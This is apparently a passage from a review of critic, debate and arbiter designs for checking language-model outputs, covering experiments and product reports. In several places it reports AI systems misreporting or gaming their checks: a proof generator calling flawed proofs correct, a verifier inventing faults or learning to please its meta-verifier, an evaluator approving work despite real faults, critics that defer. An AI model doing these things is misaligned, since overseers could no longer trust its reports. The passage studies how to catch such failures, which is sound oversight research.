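Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue on theoretical grounds that more rounds may not help, because exchanging answers leaves a debater's expected chance of being right unchanged. That chance is a martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The debate averages that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used in PACE come from their experiments.

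Their model gives each debater a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each round it reads the others' answers along with its own and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. Suppose a debater has 3 units on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It now reads five answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average it adds 3 units to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, which leaves its belief at 6/10, or 0.6 again. In general, if the total weight is A, the belief is p and the debater reads n answers that are each right with probability p, then

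expected new belief = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

A single debate can still move towards or away from the right answer. The formula implies only that the gains and losses cancel on average.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Each debater counts the others' answers but ignores their reasons, and the others are on average exactly as likely to be right as it is. A right answer is therefore no more persuasive than a wrong one. Quoting the faulty line of code is meant to make a critic's valid flags more convincing than its invalid ones, and the theorem does not apply to a critic for which this works. It applies better to models that yield to each other without evidence, as in the false consensus that Qiu and Gill observed.

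The experiments used five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In ordinary debate every copy reads all the answers, and the copies vote at the end. In the centralised version, one copy reads the others' answers and writes a new one, much like an arbiter that synthesises. The average accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
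| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

More rounds of ordinary debate made the final vote less accurate. Some debaters probably got worse, since a single Qwen answer on arithmetic was right 81 per cent of the time, while the vote after five rounds of debate was right only 67 per cent of the time. A vote can also become less accurate when each debater is as accurate as before, because voting improves accuracy less when the voters have become more alike.

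Qwen's whole deficit in the two-round debates also comes from arithmetic, where voting without debate got 99 per cent of the sums right and debate got 76 per cent. On the other six tests, the two methods' average scores were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different professional personas, debate scored 84 per cent on medicine and voting scored 82.

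A further experiment biased the debate towards right answers. In one version, a debater that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which requires knowing the answer in advance. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71 per cent to 82.9. An arbiter would achieve the same result if it never let an invalid criticism replace a right answer. Two realistic versions used the majority answer as a guide instead and reached 75.2 and 75.8 per cent, which was better than plain debate but below the 76.9 per cent for a vote without debate.

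### Criticising the criticism

Adding levels of critique rests on a different hypothesis. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and that this stays true at each further level. A reader who could not check a long proof might still be able to check a review of it, because the review has already identified the steps that matter.

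In Wen and colleagues' procedure, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question, explains which parts are right or wrong and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the same two answers and two first-level critiques, then does the same. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. If each answer or critique counts as one unit of work, the first level takes 3 units, the second 5 and the third 7, so they compared each level with majority votes that used about the same number of units.

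In the first experiment, people filled every role. There were 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, and five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. The votes in this table each used about 5 units of work, as the second level did:

| Test | One answer | Vote of answers | One critique | Vote of critiques | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
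| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The second level beat a vote of direct answers on every test, but it added little to first-level criticism. Its lead over a vote of critiques was largest in mathematics, at 4 points, or two to three questions out of 64. It had almost no lead on the two reading tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level, which scored 67.2 per cent on English reading and 93.8 per cent on mathematics, compared with 63.3 and 91.2 per cent for the best votes with equal effort. These gains are again only two or three questions each.

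Another control, called naive voting, takes a vote of all the judgments that a critic has read. It is too weak to show much, because at the first level there are only two judgments, and a vote of two, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate than a single judgment.

The results also do not show that the higher levels are inherently easier. Participants became more confident at each level and usually took no longer, but they also had more existing work to draw on. A second-level critic who ignored the critiques could still compare the two original answers.

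In the second experiment, people worked with models that were better at the task than they were. Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and a person wrote the last critique. The tests were hard school mathematics and an English exam for language students. This is how often the people and the models were right:

| Test and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person, first level | Person, second level | Person, third level |
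|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

People who read the model's answers did better than either people alone or the model alone, but with the 72B model on English, their first-level critiques were right on only about one more question than the model's answers. In all three rows, accuracy peaked at the second level and fell by one to three questions at the third, so the claim that each level is easier than the last did not hold here. The tabulated results for this experiment include no votes with equal effort, so they do not show whether several people reading the model's answers directly would have done as well.

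### How many levels to use when models supervise models

The third experiment had no people in it. A supervised model solved mathematics problems and criticised its own work up to a chosen level, and then a supervisor wrote the final critique. Wen and colleagues used those critiques to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and had it choose among several solutions to each of 512 test problems. Their measure was

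performance recovered = (share of chosen solutions that are right) / (share of problems with at least one right solution)

All the supervisors and supervised models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers retrained them on the same examples so that they differed mainly in size. When a 7B supervisor checked larger models, extra levels of self-critique generally helped. When the supervisor was larger than the model it checked, it did best by criticising the answers directly. A stronger model's self-critiques can show a weak supervisor where to look, while a weak model's self-critiques may only mislead a strong supervisor. This suggests that a pipeline should give a weak arbiter the critiques but have a strong one judge the answer directly. The experiment covered only one model family and one subject, so other pairings need to be tested separately.

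Wen and colleagues also tested models that wrote every level alone, and in most cases the higher levels did not beat the original answers. A breakdown for two models helps explain why. It sorts the cases by whether the two answers or critiques that a critic had to judge were right, and gives the share of cases in which the critic's own answer was right:

| Model and level | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
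|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, first | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, second | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma2 9B, third | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, third | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

Qwen almost always accepted what its two inputs agreed on, and when they disagreed it did little better than chance. A critic like that is about as accurate as its average input. For example, if both inputs are right on 45 per cent of questions, only one is right on 30 per cent and neither is right on 25 per cent, the average input is right 60 per cent of the time. With Qwen's first-level rates, the critic would be right about 61 per cent of the time. This gain is close to the zero that the martingale model predicts.

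The figures for two wrong inputs look worse than they should because the model was told to decide which person's answer was correct, which implied that one of them was. The human participants could reject both. Designers should explicitly give critics and arbiters the same option.

### What happens to bias

Voting reduces only random error, so comparing repeated criticism with a vote of the same model's answers gives a rough test of which kind of error the criticism reduces. If criticism does no better than the vote, the improvement may be only a reduction in random error. If it does clearly better on questions that the model usually gets wrong, it has probably reduced a bias in the answers. The critic's inflated scores are a separate bias, which can grow while the answers stay the same or even improve.

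By this test, one of Wen and colleagues' results suggests that a model can reduce its own bias without help. The result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On the questions that Qwen2.5 14B got right less than 70 per cent of the time, a single answer was right in 25.7 per cent of cases, a vote in 22.4 per cent and a first-level critique in 39.6 per cent. Comparing two answers apparently helped the model reject a misconception it would usually have repeated. The second and third levels added nothing, at 37.9 and 38.7 per cent. The selection of questions also makes critiques look more effective, because it leaves out those the model usually got right, where a critic has the most opportunity to reject a right answer.

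The other clear reductions relied on outside information. *LUCID* (2026) uses a sample of cases with known labels to learn how a model's scores differ from the truth, then corrects the scores statistically. With a sample of 10,000, this cut the bias by 79 per cent.

| Result | What changed | Different model as critic? | External check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, InstructScore | Score bias fell and translations improved | Yes | Yes, a reference translation |
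| *LUCID* | Score bias fell | No, a statistical correction | Yes, known labels |
| Lee and colleagues, with guidance | The actor repaired faults it had not found alone | Yes, for most models | Partly, a checklist applied by GPT-4.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Bias in the answers probably fell, at the first level only | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues, voting | Random error fell | No | No |
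| Xu and colleagues, self-critique | Score bias grew | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues, shared history | Score bias grew | No | No |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Bias in confidence grew | No | No |

None of these experiments separates the effect of using a different model from the effect of an external check. InstructScore was both a different model and the only component with access to the reference translation, so its success does not show that a second model without the reference would have helped. In Wen and colleagues' human experiments, different people wrote the answers and the critiques, but voting achieved most of the same gain, so the gain may come largely from reducing random error.

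People can provide the outside information too. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model revised answers using criticism from human experts, and 100 participants then rated the results. The average rating rose from 6.87 to 7.33 out of 10 after one revision.

An external check also stops helping once the pipeline has used all the information the check provides. *LUCID* shows that after one ideal correction, more rounds with the same labels cannot reveal anything new about the cases, and it runs the later rounds only to confirm that the first was enough. Similarly, once a critic has correctly compared every claim with a fixed source document, another round can only catch errors that the revision introduced.

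## Trained critics and people as arbiters

Repeating a round leaves the critic's weights unchanged, but training changes them. In reinforcement learning, a critic writes many critiques, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. What the critic learns depends on the reward, and each of the common choices has a weakness:

| The critic's reward | What it requires | How a poor critic could still earn it |
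|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer correctly | An answer key or expert scores | Reaching the right verdict for an invented reason |
| Getting a correct revision from the actor | An answer key and an actor | Approving answers that were already right |
| High ratings from people | Paid raters | Raising plausible faults that raters cannot check |

An answer key is an external check, but it is only available during training. Once in use, the critic has to work without it.

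### Judging the answer and improving it

*Critique-RL* trains a critic for discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and helpfulness, the ability to give useful advice. The actor's weights stay fixed during this training.

The obvious reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers tried this and two variants on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. One variant subtracted the original answer's score. The other gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong revision.

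The critic became too cautious with the plain reward and with the subtraction. It stopped the actor from changing right answers to wrong ones but did little to get wrong answers corrected. With the reward that favoured corrections, it got more wrong answers corrected but did little to stop the actor from changing right ones to wrong. In every case the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

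A short calculation shows why the last reward makes a critic aggressive. Suppose the critic believes an answer is right with probability q, and that an objection repairs a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and spoils a right one 30 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. Under the plain reward, objecting pays more than approving if

(1 − q) × 0.5 > q × 0.3

which holds when q is below 62.5 per cent. That threshold also produces the most right answers. When a spoiled answer costs only 0.2, the right-hand side shrinks to q × 0.3 × 0.2, and the critic gains by objecting even if it is 89 per cent sure that the answer is right.

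The plain reward is therefore a sensible target, and it probably fails because of how the critic learns. A critic that correctly calls an answer wrong gets no reward if the actor fails to fix it, but one that approves a right answer almost always gets a reward. Subtracting the original answer's score doesn't correct this imbalance, because the critic can't affect that score.

*Critique-RL* solves the problem in two stages. In stage I the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key, whatever the actor does next. Stage II adds a reward for the revision but keeps one for the verdict:

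reward = (1 if the revision is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (drift from the stage I critic)

Drift measures how far the critic's word probabilities have moved since stage I, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results are not sensitive to it.

These are the actor's final accuracies with Qwen2.5-7B in both roles. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision, and AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

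| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.84% | 78.77% | 59.45% | 67.59% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% | 85.20% |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 9.02 points over using no critic, but the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. The separate first stage matters less than one might expect from a two-stage design. Without it, the 3B version lost only 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, because stage II still rewarded correct verdicts. Removing the safeguards for judgement from stage II lowered the scores slightly more, by 1.3 and 3.2 points.

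The actor and critic began as copies of the same model, but training made the critic much better at judging the actor's work. A critic can therefore learn to catch more of the actor's errors even when both start from the same model, at least when the critic's judgments can be checked against an answer key.

Unlike most studies of critics, this one also compares criticism with voting at an equal number of calls. On MATH, one draft, one critique and one revision reached 58.4 per cent, while a vote over three answers from an actor trained directly by reinforcement learning reached 52.4. With twelve calls each, the figures were 65.9 and 56.8. SCoRe, which trains a single model to correct itself, came closer to the 58.4 per cent, with 56.5, so a separate critic may not be necessary for most of the benefit.

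The gain shrank when the 7B critic supervised a much stronger actor, Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent. On TheoremQA, a harder test from outside the training data, it rose from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. The critic correctly judged 46.6 per cent of the TheoremQA answers, while rival critics scored between 21 and 23 per cent, close to what a critic would get by approving every answer. A critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.6 per cent of the time.

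The TheoremQA figures also imply that the trained critic rejected at least 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the number of right answers rose by about 2. Rejecting wrong answers does not help much if neither model can find the right one.

### Training the actor and critic as a team

Estornell and colleagues train both the actor and the critic, scoring each message by how likely it is to lead to a right final answer. They have the models write three versions of each message: a natural one, one prompted with the right answer, and one prompted with a wrong answer. If the version prompted with the right answer raises the chance of success enough, they pair it with the natural version and mark it as preferred. If the version prompted with a wrong answer lowers the chance enough, they pair it with the natural version and mark the natural one as preferred.

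Training then makes the preferred message in each pair more likely and the other less likely, a method called direct preference optimisation. The critic learns first, and the actor then learns to respond to that critic. By pairing trained models with untrained partners, the researchers could measure what each contributed. These are averages over their five question sets after five rounds of discussion:

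| Base model | Debate between untrained models | Only actor trained | Only critic trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

Training the critic helped when the actor was untrained but added little once the actor was trained. The additional gain was 0.5 points for Llama, 1.3 for Mistral and −0.2 for Gemma. In some tests, the trained actor's first answer, written before it saw any feedback, was already better than the untrained actor's, so part of its advantage does not come from criticism. A second round of training had unpredictable effects. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, it raised Mistral's score from 51.9 to 60.1 per cent and lowered Gemma's from 51.3 to 47.5.

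Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics were too agreeable, while trained ones disagreed more often and in more detail. This is encouraging, given how readily Qiu and Gill's auditor deferred to the reviewer. But a critic that disagrees more may raise more invalid flags as well as more valid ones, and the published comparisons do not distinguish between them.

Joint training could also lead the two models to make the same errors. Both start from the same base model and learn from the same questions, and the actor adapts to one critic. The answer key counters this by penalising shared mistakes that the training questions expose. However, the method discards a question if neither guided message changes the outcome enough, so the models learn nothing from an error that persists even after a message written with knowledge of the right answer.

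The trained critics also improved untrained actors, so they had learned more than how to communicate with one particular partner. This is only weak evidence of independence, because those actors were untrained copies of the same base model. A direct test would measure how often the actor is wrong and the critic approves, before and after training, on kinds of questions not used in training. Estornell and colleagues trained and tested each team on the same kind of task.

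### A small critic for a larger actor

Many developers cannot train their actor because they rent it from another company. In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the actor unchanged and train only a small open model to supervise it. The actor is Claude Sonnet 4, which talks with a simulated customer and can take actions in the customer's account.

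In τ-bench, where the actor serves customers of a shop or an airline, the critic steps in only before an action that changes the records, such as cancelling a flight. In UserBench, where the actor plans trips, the critic steps in before a final recommendation. The critic looks for actions that break a rule and for refusals based on a rule that does not exist. The actor reads the critic's comment, revises its proposal once and proceeds without an arbiter ruling on the objection.

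To create training examples, Jiang and colleagues took existing conversations and reconstructed the task behind each one. They ran the actor alone five times on every task and kept the tasks it failed at least twice. They ran the actor with an untrained critic five times on each of these, then trained the critic to imitate its own comments from the conversations that succeeded and contained at least one objection. These conversations yielded 1,184 examples for the shop, 2,363 for the airline and 1,438 for travel planning.

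The τ-bench columns show the share of tasks completed. UserBench gives 1 for the best option, 0.8 for an acceptable but more expensive one, and 0 for a wrong one. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Critic | Shop (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | UserBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.4% | 0.328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 49.2% | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 73.6% | 52.8% | 0.380 |
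| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 76.5% | 54.0% | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.5% | 54.4% | 0.418 |

After training, the 8B critic matched a model four times its size on τ-bench and beat it on UserBench. On τ-bench, training itself added only between three and four completed tasks for the shop and less than one for the airline. Claude was a worse critic of its own work than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a critic does not need to be as capable as the actor. The result also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers from another model family help more. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because no other large model served as critic.

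This way of collecting examples can leave shared blind spots in place, because the critic learns only from objections it could already raise. If it never detects a certain kind of error, the successful conversations will contain no example of catching it. Some examples may also be bad, since the actor could complete a task despite an invalid objection.

### Checking that an objection is real

A critic can judge an answer correctly and still invent the fault it reports. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. A generator writes the proof. A verifier then checks it against a rubric, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

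Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the training data. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier first earned

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where format is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score of 0.5 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist.

The remedy is a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's reports to train it. Its own rating of a report, between 0 and 1, then became another factor:

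reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier can now lose its whole reward for inventing a fault. With this change, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. New expert ratings would show whether the reports really improved, but the paper includes none for this comparison. Better reports would be useful even without more accurate scores, because a generator revising its proof needs a description of the faults.

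Shao and colleagues also found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the generator to assess itself honestly, using a reward that gives the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator describes it accurately and nothing if the generator presents it as perfect.

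As the proofs got harder to mark, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every fault it reports. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no faults, the proof counts as correct. A proof with an error that the verifier never finds would therefore enter the next round of training labelled as correct, and the next verifier would learn to pass it. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

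The final results are better evidence because mathematicians marked them. In the most intensive tests, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, more than 4,000 texts in total, then revised for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its work. Self-critique can therefore be reliable after this much training, at least in mathematics. The tests do not isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

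### People who rule on a critic's flags

Early work on trained critics aimed to help people make the final judgement. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find faults in short summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each question, six reviewers examined one summary each. Each kind of summary had one reviewer who was given eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human critiques, and one who worked without them.

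Reviewers with help found about 50 per cent more faults than those without, and took about as long per fault. They found the hidden flaw in misleading summaries 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent without help. The writers of those summaries judged whether each objection was valid, and accepted 71 per cent of objections from reviewers with help and 73 per cent from those without. With help, the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

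McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, without knowing which model had written which. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT. The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for, and they agreed with each other much more often when they had a description of the bug.

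The reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did, partly because people made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved. For the combined condition, the researchers gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments to keep, edit or delete. On bugs that had occurred naturally, the results were:

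| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a person's critique | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| Coverage of serious bugs | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

The person in the combined condition acted much like an arbiter. Reviewers often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they removed some invalid comments without finding many more bugs. The test on natural bugs also makes the reviewers look better than they are, because it included only bugs that a person had already caught.

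CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. Researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, and sent the answers it criticised to a second reviewer along with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. The gap overstates the benefit of the critiques, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and the reviewers read its criticism before rating them.

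Finding more faults does not always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find a correct one, but they sampled only one critique per solution, and the critic often missed the bug. Both studies used models that are now very old, but this experiment still shows why tests of human arbiters should measure whether their verdicts are right.

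In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court filings to check whether a claimant had met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a claim. An assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 per cent, and cut review time by 24 to 34 per cent. Their confidence did not rise significantly. The assistant checked filings rather than another model's answer, but the reviewers' task was similar to an arbiter's. They could look up the cited passages, whereas the contractors judging competition code had no similar check because they could not run tests.

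People may still rely on a critique too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this problem in people overseeing an AI they know is mostly right. Wen and colleagues found that people could improve on answers from models that were better than them at the task, which suggests that people don't simply defer.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original human reviews had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four raters disagreed with the AI, which rated the paper 8 and found nothing to object to when it assessed its own critique. But their ratings were much closer together than the original ones, which raises the concern that the critique anchored them by pulling their judgements towards a common starting point.

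One paper and four people are too few to show how common this is, and people might also agree more because the critique gave them the same useful facts. If anchoring is the cause, four human arbiters who read the same critique provide less evidence than four independent judges would, and the same is true of a panel of similar models. Asking each person for a provisional verdict before showing the critique would preserve their independent opinions, but it would take some of the time the critique was supposed to save.

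## Reports from systems in use

Several companies have built critics into their products and published the results. These reports can show that a design works on long, realistic tasks, as well as where it fails and what it costs. They rarely show how much the critic contributed, because few companies report results for the same system without a critic, and companies usually evaluate their own systems. Companies also choose what to publish, so failed designs are probably underrepresented.

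### A critic that operates the application

In March 2026 Anthropic published a developer's account of a system that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. Anthropic's model Claude plays three roles in the system. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator (the actor) writes the program, and an evaluator (the critic) tests it.

The developer first tried the generator and evaluator on web page design, where no software test can determine whether a page is good. Both received criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, explored it, scored it and wrote a critique. The loop ran 5 to 15 times and could take four hours.

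The scores rose and then levelled off. Later pages tended to be better, but the developer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run over the last one. A pipeline that returns only its final version would lose those pages, so it makes sense to keep every version and choose at the end.

Some of the improvement came from the criteria rather than the evaluator's criticism. Even the first page in a run, written before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page Claude designed without the criteria. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike.

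For whole applications, the developer had the generator and evaluator agree on what counted as "done" before each stage of work. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. One agreement listed 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

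Operating the application gives the evaluator an external check, such as whether a button works. The agreed criteria are less independent because two copies of Claude write them. If both overlook a requirement, the evaluator may never test for it.

The system has no separate arbiter, so the evaluator rules on its own flags. In early runs it found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Anthropic reports that separating the evaluator from the generator does not by itself remove leniency. Qiu and Gill similarly found that a separate reviewer did no better than self-critique. Anthropic still favours separation because making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

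The developer tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions, which took several rounds. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in features deep in the application. The tuning also matched it to one person's judgement, and the same person judged the finished applications.

### When the critic is worth its cost

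The developer compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though a wall that the player couldn't jump over blocked one level. The full system cost more than 20 times as much.

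The comparison used one build of each kind, so luck could account for some of the difference. The full system had a planner as well as an evaluator, and the planner turned the request into a specification with 16 features, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect. It also does not show what the single agent could have done with 20 attempts and a person to pick the best.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the system's developer removed its parts one at a time to see what changed. This was closer to a controlled test, although one person still judged the results. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the work split into stages, so the developer moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped on tasks near the limit of the generator's ability.

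One of these was a music production program, which took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator's first review found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and its second found that the record button did not record. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music.

The pattern fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a more accurate actor leaves the critic less to repair. A critic can therefore stop being worth using when the actor's model changes, so a designer should repeat the comparison after each upgrade.

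Google's coding agent, Jules, has a simpler critic. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, explain that the critic reads a finished code change, flags faults and leaves Jules to fix them. It can then review the new version, and this repeats until it finds no further issues. At launch the critic could not use tools such as a code interpreter, so it had to judge changes by reading them. One of their examples is a change that passes every test but fails on inputs the tests do not cover, a fault that a reader might catch. They do not report how often the critic finds such faults or raises false alarms.

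### GPT drafts and Claude reviews

Microsoft gives the two roles to models from different companies in Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that searches the web and a user's work documents and writes reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, announced two features, Critique and Council.

In Critique, OpenAI's GPT does the research and writes a draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Claude considers whether the sources are reliable, whether the report fully answers the request and whether each key claim has a precise citation. According to the post, reviewing the draft should not make Claude a second author, but Claude then produces the improved report itself. It therefore does both the critic's job and the broadest version of the arbiter's, and the post describes no later check on its changes.

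Microsoft tested Critique on a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, built the set from requests that people had made to Perplexity Deep Research, a rival tool. All but one of them work for Perplexity. A model judges each report against an average of 39 criteria, about half of which concern factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as harmful medical advice:

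score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

The result is limited to the range from 0 to 100 per cent.

Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88 per cent, higher than Perplexity Deep Research, which implies scores of about 57 for Critique and 50 for Perplexity. But the same Perplexity system scored 70.5 in the main results of Zhong and colleagues, who used Gemini-3-Pro as the judge. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges in Zhong and colleagues' paper. Readers therefore need to know which judge was used to interpret a score on this benchmark.

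The lead over Perplexity is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the scores compare two whole products. Microsoft tested only its own system and took its rivals' scores from the original paper. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's newer Deep Research tool, based on GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly*.

The tasks may also be unusually hard for Perplexity. Zhong and colleagues selected difficult requests by looking for signs that users were unhappy with Perplexity's answers. They also sent a task's criteria back for revision if Perplexity scored above 90 per cent. Neither filter used answers from Microsoft's system, which could have given that system an advantage, although Perplexity still came first in the original paper.

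Microsoft also compared Critique with a single-model version of Researcher, using the same judge. Adding the reviewer raised scores by 3.33 for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. If these are points on the same 100-point scale, the reviewer added roughly three points overall, less than half of the lead over Perplexity. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields, all except academic questions and searches for hard-to-find information.

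This second comparison is much better evidence that reviewing helps, but it does not show that the reviewer has to come from another company. Critique adds a second pass as well as a second model, and gauravanand reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft or was given the same extra compute. The post also gives no figure for the added cost. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the gain, because a GPT judge that favoured its own family's writing would tend to give lower scores to reports that Claude had rewritten.

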